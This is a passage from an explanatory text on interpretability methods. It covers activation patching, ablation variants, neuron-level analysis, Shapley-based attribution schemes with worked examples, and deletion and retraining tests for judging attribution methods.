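An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for Paris. For example, if D is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 2 in the third, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones matter.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because probability can hide components that work against that answer. In one of their experiments, the probability had already fallen to 0.03 in the second run, so such a component could hardly lower it further.

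### The replacement problem inside the model

Activation patching needs a second prompt, and the choice of prompt matters for the same reason as the choice of replacement in input masking. Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower" instead of using a matched prompt such as the Colosseum one. The noise removes the information but gives the model a kind of input it never received in training.

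Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts in the language model GPT-2 XL. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effects with noise peaked clearly around layer 16, which seems to show where the model looks up the fact. That peak was not noticeable with matched prompts. The highest effect was two to five times larger with noise than with matched prompts, depending on how many layers they restored together.

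A second experiment suggests why. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the heads behave the same way but attend to "John". If noise is added to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

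Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that direct the name movers. This repaired the output fully after the matched change (an effect of 1.04) but only about halfway after the noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did.

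The same choice arises in ablation, where a researcher disables a component to see what depends on it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the main options, most of which have a close counterpart among the ways to mask an input:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Counterpart for inputs | How it can create an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Baseline of zeros | The component may never output zero |
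| Mean | Its average over many prompts | Baseline of averages | The average may lie between the values that occur |
| Resampled | Its value on a random other prompt | Marginal replacement | The value is real but may contradict the other activations |
| Matched prompt | Its value on a prompt that differs only in the relevant detail | Loosely, conditional replacement | Contradictions are rarer but still possible |

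Zero ablation is generally the harshest form of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later ones that are relevant. Mean ablation keeps the component's average contribution. In that paper's experiments, a reduced model needed more of its components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with their means.

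Even activations from a matched prompt can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple shape in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc. Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. As with the never-married husband in the census table, each value is ordinary and only the combination is impossible. Grant and colleagues show that with enough patches this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

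### Ablation with the least harmful constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablating a component can damage a model's output. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the component carried. Spoofing, the internal equivalent of missingness bias, inserts false information, which makes the model process the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state it never entered during training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the output depends on the component's information.

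Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ loss( output with the component set to a, original output ) ]

Researchers find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than a*, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Zero, mean and resampled ablation all delete the same information as a*, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

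Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from matched prompts.

| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with matched-prompt ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |
| Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's, for the median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |

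Optimal ablation provably does the least damage, so the interesting result is how much less it does. For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Even mean ablation did three times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson also found smaller circuits with lower loss when they searched using optimal ablation.

The constant a* need not be a value that the component ever outputs, because optimal ablation selects a replacement by how little it harms the model's performance, regardless of how natural it is. The method also measures a fairly narrow kind of importance. Suppose a component outputs the same signal on every prompt in the task, such as one that makes the model answer with a name. The best constant is that signal, so the measured importance is zero, even though the model might fail completely without it. Zero ablation would detect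 this dependence.

### Right answers by the wrong route

In later work, Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of changing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution, but they don't think this is always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a table of weights W, and the change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change doesn't affect that layer's output. A change is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural prompts never use. The model may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but by a different mechanism from the one she thinks she has found.

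It is hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody knows the true mechanism in most models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. Each pathway turns on only when a particular internal quantity exceeds the highest level it reaches on any test prompt, so the pathway does not affect ordinary behaviour. They then switched the pathways off to see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

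The first test was whether distance from natural activations identifies the misleading successes. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the other task, matching verbs to subjects, neither measure scored above 0.62. A researcher therefore can't trust an intervention just because the altered activation looks normal.

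Liu and Chen's own test repeats the run while keeping every later neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better on some of these cases, but not reliably.

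Methods that search for a successful intervention are especially easy to mislead, because they count any route to the right answer as a success. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses training to find the directions in a model's activations that carry a given piece of information. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, those pathways accounted for most of the effect in 81–100% of the method's successes.

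But Liu and Chen had planted these pathways themselves. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on the verb task when the search was not allowed to use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary patching therefore looks fairly safe by this measure, although the check would miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

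### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers also have to decide which internal units to study. The obvious choice is the neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concludes that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

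Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a long list. These features are internal patterns, not parts of the input. Anthropic (2025) describes the resulting approach as finding the features, then describing the circuits through which they interact. Because the second network only approximates the first, researchers must ask whether they are still explaining the original model, much as they must with retrained models.

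Work in 2026 has made single neurons look much more promising. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons in MLP layers describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

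Cammarata's main estimate is for the language model Qwen3-32B and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the new figures preliminary, and they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

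*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The connection becomes clear once one knows that the tool is John the Ripper and that the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one role, since a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts.

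*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, provides the most detailed evidence. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied in another Qwen model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's role. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

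A model can be hard to understand even if most of its neurons are easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token is about twenty times as high in the largest model, because it has so many more neurons in total. A complete account of one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow.

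Other researchers are more sceptical of Cammarata's argument as a whole. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure could be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can know each neuron's main function without knowing how billions of connections combine those functions to produce an answer.

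### In defence of input scores

Defenders of input attribution can argue that inputs have agreed meanings. A doctor, a patient and a regulator all understand "no fatigue" in roughly the same way, so they can debate its score without first settling what it refers to. The meaning of a neuron, however, is a hypothesis. For years the cat-and-car neuron was a standard example of one unit responding to unrelated concepts, but one of the people who studied it now thinks it detects a shape. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. An explanation in terms of neurons can therefore identify the wrong neurons or mislabel the right ones.

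Input scores also work on any model, whereas a circuit found in InceptionV1 is not direct evidence of how a lender's boosted trees work. Kästner and Crook hope that findings will transfer between similar networks, and they think researchers needn't examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network. But they accept that mechanistic work takes far more time, money and skill, and that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

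The approaches also have more in common than the criticism of input scores suggests. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that scores for input features, training examples and internal components all share one form. Each method takes a model's output and assigns numbers to a list of things that might have contributed to it. The techniques match too:

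| Technique | Applied to inputs | Applied to internal components |
|---|---|---|
| Change one part and record the effect | Covering image patches | Activation patching |
| Average over coalitions | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to many removals | LIME | COAR |

To apply the Shapley value to a model's internal components, for instance, the analyst lets S be a set of components instead of features and defines v(S) as the model's performance with only those components intact. The rest of the formula stays the same. The analyst still has to decide what replaces the missing components, so the dispute over masking arises here too.

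Zhang and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that these fields have different aims and have done well by developing separately. Their shared form weakens the claim that input scores are the wrong kind of explanation, because a map of patching effects has the same limitation of showing which components mattered but not what they computed. Olah and colleagues got further with the curve circuit because they described what each group of neurons did and then rebuilt the circuit.

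Internal scores can still reveal things that input scores miss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model might show no reliance on a sensitive feature while some of its neurons encode a biased pattern. For example, if a lender has deleted the gender column, an analyst who has internal access and thinks to look could still find neurons that combine occupation, purchases and first name into a good guess at gender. She could then test whether the model's decisions depend on those neurons.

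## Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data

Marginal replacement gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, while conditional replacement gives credit to any feature that carries information about the model's output, even if the model ignores it. Most papers on the subject treat one of these behaviors as a defect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, argue that the right choice depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model treats her application, so they recommend marginal replacement, which is "true to the model". A biologist who trains a model to predict how cancers respond to a drug wants to learn which genes matter. She has little interest in that particular model, since many others would fit the data as well, so they recommend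 conditional replacement, which is "true to the data".

### A linear model with two correlated features

One of the models in the paper, f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, is simple enough to work out by hand. The input is (1, 1, 1). Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is r, and x₁ is independent of both.

In any linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores are therefore 1, 2 and 3, whatever r is.

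For the conditional scores, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to r, and the reverse holds too. Since x₁ always adds exactly 1, we can leave it out:

| Known features | Expected x₂ | Expected x₃ | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₂ | 1 | r | 2 + 3r |
| Only x₃ | r | 1 | 3 + 2r |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

score of x₂ = ½(2 + 3r) + ½[5 − (3 + 2r)] = 2 + r/2

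score of x₃ = ½(3 + 2r) + ½[5 − (2 + 3r)] = 3 − r/2

At r = 0 the conditional scores equal the marginal scores. At r = 0.9 they are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so x₂ and x₃ look almost equally important even though their coefficients are 2 and 3. Both sets of scores add up to 6, and both are accurate. The marginal scores are accurate because resetting x₃ to its average while leaving x₂ alone lowers the output by 3, and the conditional scores are accurate because someone trying to guess the output would find x₂ nearly as useful as x₃.

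This amounts to sharing credit between correlated features, as researchers often describe it, only on inputs where the features agree. At (1, 1, −1), again with r = 0.9, the marginal scores are 1, 2 and −3, and the conditional scores are 1, 4.25 and −5.25. If x₂ is added before x₃, its high value raises the expected value of x₃. If x₂ is added after x₃, its actual value replaces a low estimate based on x₃. Either way, adding x₂ changes the expected output by more than its own term in the formula.

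### Three studies, and what each could have found

Chen and colleagues then used health-survey records of 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, so marginal replacement gave it a score of zero. Conditional replacement gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with the features the model does use.

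Both results follow from the definitions, so this is more an illustration than a test. But it shows an awkward property of conditional scores, since adding body mass index to the explanation lowered the relative importance of the other four features even though the model had not changed. An analyst could add any number of columns that the model never receives, and each one that correlates with the output would be assigned some of the importance. Chen and colleagues say this could be useful for exposing a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had removed, but they acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

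The second study used data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default and ranked each applicant's features by their attribution scores. They then reset up to ten features to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

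The marginal ranking was almost certain to win this test because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds. Resetting feature i to its average μᵢ lowers the log odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, and this is exactly the marginal score. The test confirms that marginal scores measure the effect of editing one field of the application, which was already clear from the formula. Real applicants can't always make such an edit, since paying off a debt may change several of the model's inputs at once and applicants can't change their age.

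In the third study, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose 40 of the genes at random. They created an artificial drug response by adding up those 40 measurements and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Wherever the lists were cut off, the conditional ranking had more of the 40 genes above the cutoff than the other ranking, and both did better than a random order.

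Unlike in the loan study, either method could have done better here, but the use of a Lasso favoured conditional replacement. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops the gene that affects the outcome and keeps a correlated one, marginal replacement must give the dropped gene a score of zero. Conditional replacement gives that gene some credit, but it also credits other correlated genes that have no effect.

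Chen and colleagues checked this by training an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The Elastic Net's marginal scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the Lasso's marginal scores, and did about as well as the Lasso's conditional scores. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A biologist may therefore gain as much from changing the model as from changing how masked inputs are replaced.

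The phrase "true to the data" also slightly overstates what conditional scores show, since they reflect the data only as accurately as the model does. And the goal of the gene study was to find causes, which correlations alone can't identify.

Chen and colleagues think most explanations should be true to the model, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. They also suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, which would make the two kinds of score match.

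Their advice has not settled the dispute. Olsen and Christensen call conditional scores standard and leave marginal ones aside. Sarpong and Commey are closer to Chen and colleagues, writing that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right unless someone has a definite question, such as whether the moving company's model uses gender, which a conditional score can't answer.

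### Weighting each output by how common the input is

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by designing a value function that takes account of both the model and the data. Yeh and colleagues start from baseline replacement and multiply the model's output on each masked input by p, the probability density of that input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R) × p(x_S, b_R)

If a masked input never occurs, p is zero, so the model's output there can't affect the scores. Yeh and colleagues call the result Joint Baseline Shapley and prove that this v is the only one with a particular set of properties. The main one is robustness. If two models differ so little, or only on such rare inputs, that |f₁ − f₂| × p never exceeds some small number ε, their values of v can differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. This v meets that requirement because the difference between the two values is |f₁ − f₂| × p at the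 masked input.

The property also held in Yeh and colleagues' census experiment, where the joint-baseline score for sex was nearly the same in both networks, unlike the other methods' scores.

The method needs an estimate of p, which comes from a classifier trained to tell real inputs from masked ones. For a set of photographs, training this classifier took 74 seconds, while training the regression for conditional scores took about 50 minutes.

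The price is that the scores explain f × p instead of f. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives an example in which this goes badly wrong. Two independent features each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2), which ignores x₂. The density is p = exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2) / 2π. Multiplying them gives

f × p = exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π

The x₁ terms have cancelled. The only feature the model uses gets a score of zero, and the feature it does not use receives all of the attribution.

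Yeh and colleagues' results on photographs also reflect this change of target. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly different quantities fell. Each method produced the fastest fall in the quantity it was designed to explain, which was f × p for joint-baseline scores and f for ordinary baseline scores.

### Discarding masked inputs outside the data

Minorics and Blöbaum, who had argued for marginal replacement with Janzing, later helped to develop a compromise called ManifoldShap. It keeps their idea of intervening on the model's inputs but considers only inputs in a region Z, which the analyst chooses to approximate the data manifold:

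v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Estimate the density of the data, and let Z be the region where it exceeds some threshold. Alternatively, let Z be the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%.
2. Create masked inputs by marginal replacement.
3. Discard those outside Z and average the model's outputs on the rest.

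If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v also differ by at most δ. A large Z gives nearly the same scores as marginal replacement, so the scores still depend on unusual inputs. A smaller Z reduces this dependence but makes the scores a less accurate measure of each input's effect on the output.

The paper tests this trade-off with an outcome equal to x₁ and an unused feature x₂ that has a correlation of 0.85 with x₁. Unrestricted interventions gave x₁ the larger score on all 500 test inputs. ManifoldShap put x₂ first on 4% of them, and conditional replacement did so on more than 30%. The paper then repeats the experiment with a model altered to add 5x₂ to the output only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Unrestricted interventions now put x₂ first on over half the inputs, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. These figures are error rates only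 if a high score for x₂ is a mistake, which someone who favours conditional replacement wouldn't accept.

A more realistic test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants. The classifier used only race on natural inputs and two irrelevant columns on unnatural ones. Marginal, conditional and joint-baseline scores ranked an irrelevant column first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, ManifoldShap discarded inputs using the same boundary at which the classifier switched columns, and a real auditor would have to guess that boundary.

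The compromise also fails when features are strongly dependent. Suppose again that f = x₁, but the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the input to explain is (1, 1). When only x₂ is known, marginal replacement creates both (0, 1) and (1, 1). ManifoldShap discards (0, 1), so v = 1, just as under conditional replacement, and the unused x₂ gets half the credit. Joint-baseline scores with a baseline of (0, 0) also divide the credit equally here. With such data, finding out which of the two features the formula uses requires testing it on impossible inputs.

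### Using knowledge of how features affect each other

Conditional replacement treats every correlation alike, whether one feature causes the other or both have a common cause. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes to separate these cases. It starts from the same formula as Janzing and colleagues:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here, though, the intervention is on the real features, so setting the season to winter also lowers the temperature.

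Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals as f = 10x₂, where x₁ is the season, x₂ is the temperature, and both average zero. The input is (1, 1), and on days with x₁ = 1 the average of x₂ is 0.8. Marginal replacement gives the features scores of 0 and 10, while conditional replacement gives them 4 and 6. The causal scores depend on why the features are correlated:

| Reason for the correlation | v when only x₁ is known | Causal score of x₁ | Causal score of x₂ |
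|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Each affects the other | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The paper applies this to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal scores also credited the season, so they differed between the two days. This fits the intuition that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

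This method breaks the rule that unused features score zero, since the season would get credit even if the model never received it. The analyst also needs to know roughly which groups of features affect which others, and whether correlations within a group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. For the bicycles, the assumed order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The method still requires estimating conditional distributions, so it takes about as much computation as conditional replacement.

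Asymmetric Shapley values put the causal knowledge somewhere else. Frye and colleagues, who proposed them, keep conditional replacement but change which orders of the features count. If w(π) is the weight of an order π, and all the weights add up to 1, then

score of i = Σ w(π) × [change in v when i joins in order π]

The ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added. The asymmetric version by Frye and colleagues uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so a cause gets credit for its influence on later features. For a census model, they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

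Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which men were admitted at a higher rate than women only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second version, unrecorded referrals gave men a further advantage. Ordinary scores for gender were above zero in both cases. When department came before gender, the score for gender was close to zero in the first case and clearly positive in the second.

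The moving company's auditor could do the same by adding lifting ability before gender. If the model uses only lifting ability, adding gender changes nothing, so gender scores zero even though the method never creates an unnatural applicant. The test would fail only if gender could be predicted perfectly from lifting ability, because gender would then score zero even in a model that used gender.

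Asymmetric scores do not satisfy the symmetry axiom, so they are sensitive to the assumed order of the features. *Causal Shapley Values* illustrates this with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a model that outputs 1 when they differ. When the output is 1, each feature normally scores 1/4. If the analyst assumes that x₁ comes first, the scores become 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, even if x₁ has no effect on x₂. Frye and colleagues therefore advise analysts to have a subject expert check any causal assumptions.

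In medicine, the causal order of the features is sometimes fairly clear. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genetic data to a model that already includes tumour stage often improves its predictions very little, which can make the genes look irrelevant. But genes may affect the outcome through tumour stage, so van de Wiel and colleagues put genes first in the order. In a simple simulation, this changed the genetic feature from half as important as another feature to twice as important.

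### From the model to real causes

All the scores so far explain a model's output, but people often want to know what causes the outcome. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out when changing a model's input can reveal a direct cause. The model's probabilities must match the data exactly, the data must reflect the causal structure faithfully, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be an effect of the outcome. Under those conditions, the features whose values change the prediction on average are exactly the direct causes. If some direct causes are missing but the data includes features related to them, the method can still find those features as useful substitutes, with some false positives. If a missing cause has no such substitute, Cheng and colleagues think a causal reading is impossible.

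Medical data often include effects of the outcome, because test results are consequences of a disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can produce misleading scores. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose level depends on the carbohydrates she ate and on whether she has diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

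The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient's glucose reading is 125. If she ate 20 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the probability that she has diabetes is about 96%. If she ate 60 grams, the probability is about 3%, because breakfast accounts for most of the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts negative scores, as if they protected people from diabetes.

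Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context. They observe the feature but intervene on the context:

importance of j in context S = E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Here Y is the real outcome, and the final score averages this quantity over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights. If someone set a patient's glucose by hand, the reading would not be evidence about diabetes, so a large breakfast would no longer be a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Carbohydrates therefore score zero. According to Martin and Haufe, the causal Shapley values described above still give large breakfasts negative scores. Another variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on every feature and measures the real outcome. It scores both breakfast and glucose zero because neither causes diabetes in this example.

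The correction can also reverse a score's sign. In a second simulation, where a higher body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, high values got negative conditional scores but positive cc-Shapley scores. On real measurements of eight proteins, for which biologists already had a causal diagram, the cc-Shapley scores also stayed closer than the conditional scores to each protein's own relation with the target.

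To compute these scores, the analyst needs a causal diagram of all the variables, with no hidden common causes, and has to fit two models for every combination of feature and context. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

They also describe the disease, not any particular model. A good model of Martin and Haufe's patients correctly lowers its prediction when breakfast is larger and glucose stays the same. A doctor who wants to know whether breakfast affects diabetes should prefer the score of zero, but an engineer debugging the model needs the negative score.

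## What attribution scores can predict, and how they are tested

People usually read attribution scores to predict something, such as whether a lender would approve an applicant who earned a little more. If these predictions fail mainly because masking creates impossible inputs, realistic masking should make the scores reliable. This is hard to check because the usual tests of attribution methods also mask inputs.

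### Deletion tests

The most common test removes the features with the highest scores and records how quickly the output falls. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes the version for images:

1. Rank the pixels by score.
2. Replace the top pixels with a fixed value, a few at a time, and run the model after each step.
3. Plot the model's confidence against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

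A small area under the curve is better because it means that the model's confidence fell early. Researchers also run the test by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case a large area is better. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred image and add the highest-scoring pixels first.

A deletion test is circular if it masks features in the same way as the method under test. For example, suppose leave-one-out scores each image patch by covering it with a grey square and measuring the drop in output. A deletion test that starts by covering the top-scoring patch with the same grey square measures the same drop, so no other method can beat leave-one-out at that step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, which scores features by zeroing them. In theory, no method should do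 better than Value Zeroing on tests that measure the change in predicted probability.

Agreement between the method and the test is weak evidence that grey squares are a good way to hide information. If black patches make ResNet-50 classify an image as a crossword puzzle, they distort both the scores and the test, and the two can agree because they contain the same error.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that, for any test of this kind, a search procedure can look directly for the explanation that scores best. The explanations it found scored as well as or better than those from LIME and other established methods. The paper recommends using them, which makes sense only if the test measures what the user cares about.

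Some recent methods directly optimise the measures used to test them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves, then uses them to compare its method with others, although it also checks how the results depend on the way pixels are removed. *Learn to Rank* (2026) adds tests that its method did not optimise, including a comparison of the scores with the outlines of objects in the photographs. This comparison avoids circularity, but if a model relies on the background, even correct scores should match the outlines poorly.

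The choice of replacement value, or baseline, also affects which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six methods changed with the baseline. A good score also doesn't show that the model works the same way on masked and complete images. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that these tests never check whether a masked image produces its output through the same internal pathway.

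Another check is whether the scores add up to the output, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to guarantee this pass automatically.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of information from the strangeness of masked images. (The lead author is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their test, ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, works as follows:

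1. Train a model, and use an attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new model from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching test set, and average over five training runs.
5. Compare the result with that of a random ranking. A better method should make accuracy fall faster.

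A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained plenty of information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients) are popular methods, but all three did worse than random rankings at every level of removal and on all three data sets. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores of noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

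ROAR's weakness is that it tests the retrained models, not the one that produced the scores. *GANMEX* (2020) says that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a data set. For example, if the model is f = x₁ and the data also contain an identical column x₂, a correct ranking puts x₁ first. But once x₁ is removed, a retrained model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give the reverse ranking the same result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but reply that when accuracy does fall, the original model very probably used the removed pixels, and that testing many levels of removal should eventually reveal duplicated information.

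### Holes that reveal the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the test can also give a good attribution method a bad result. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good method selects the object, and the test removes it. The retrained model can then find the right answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high, as it would if the method had selected unimportant pixels.

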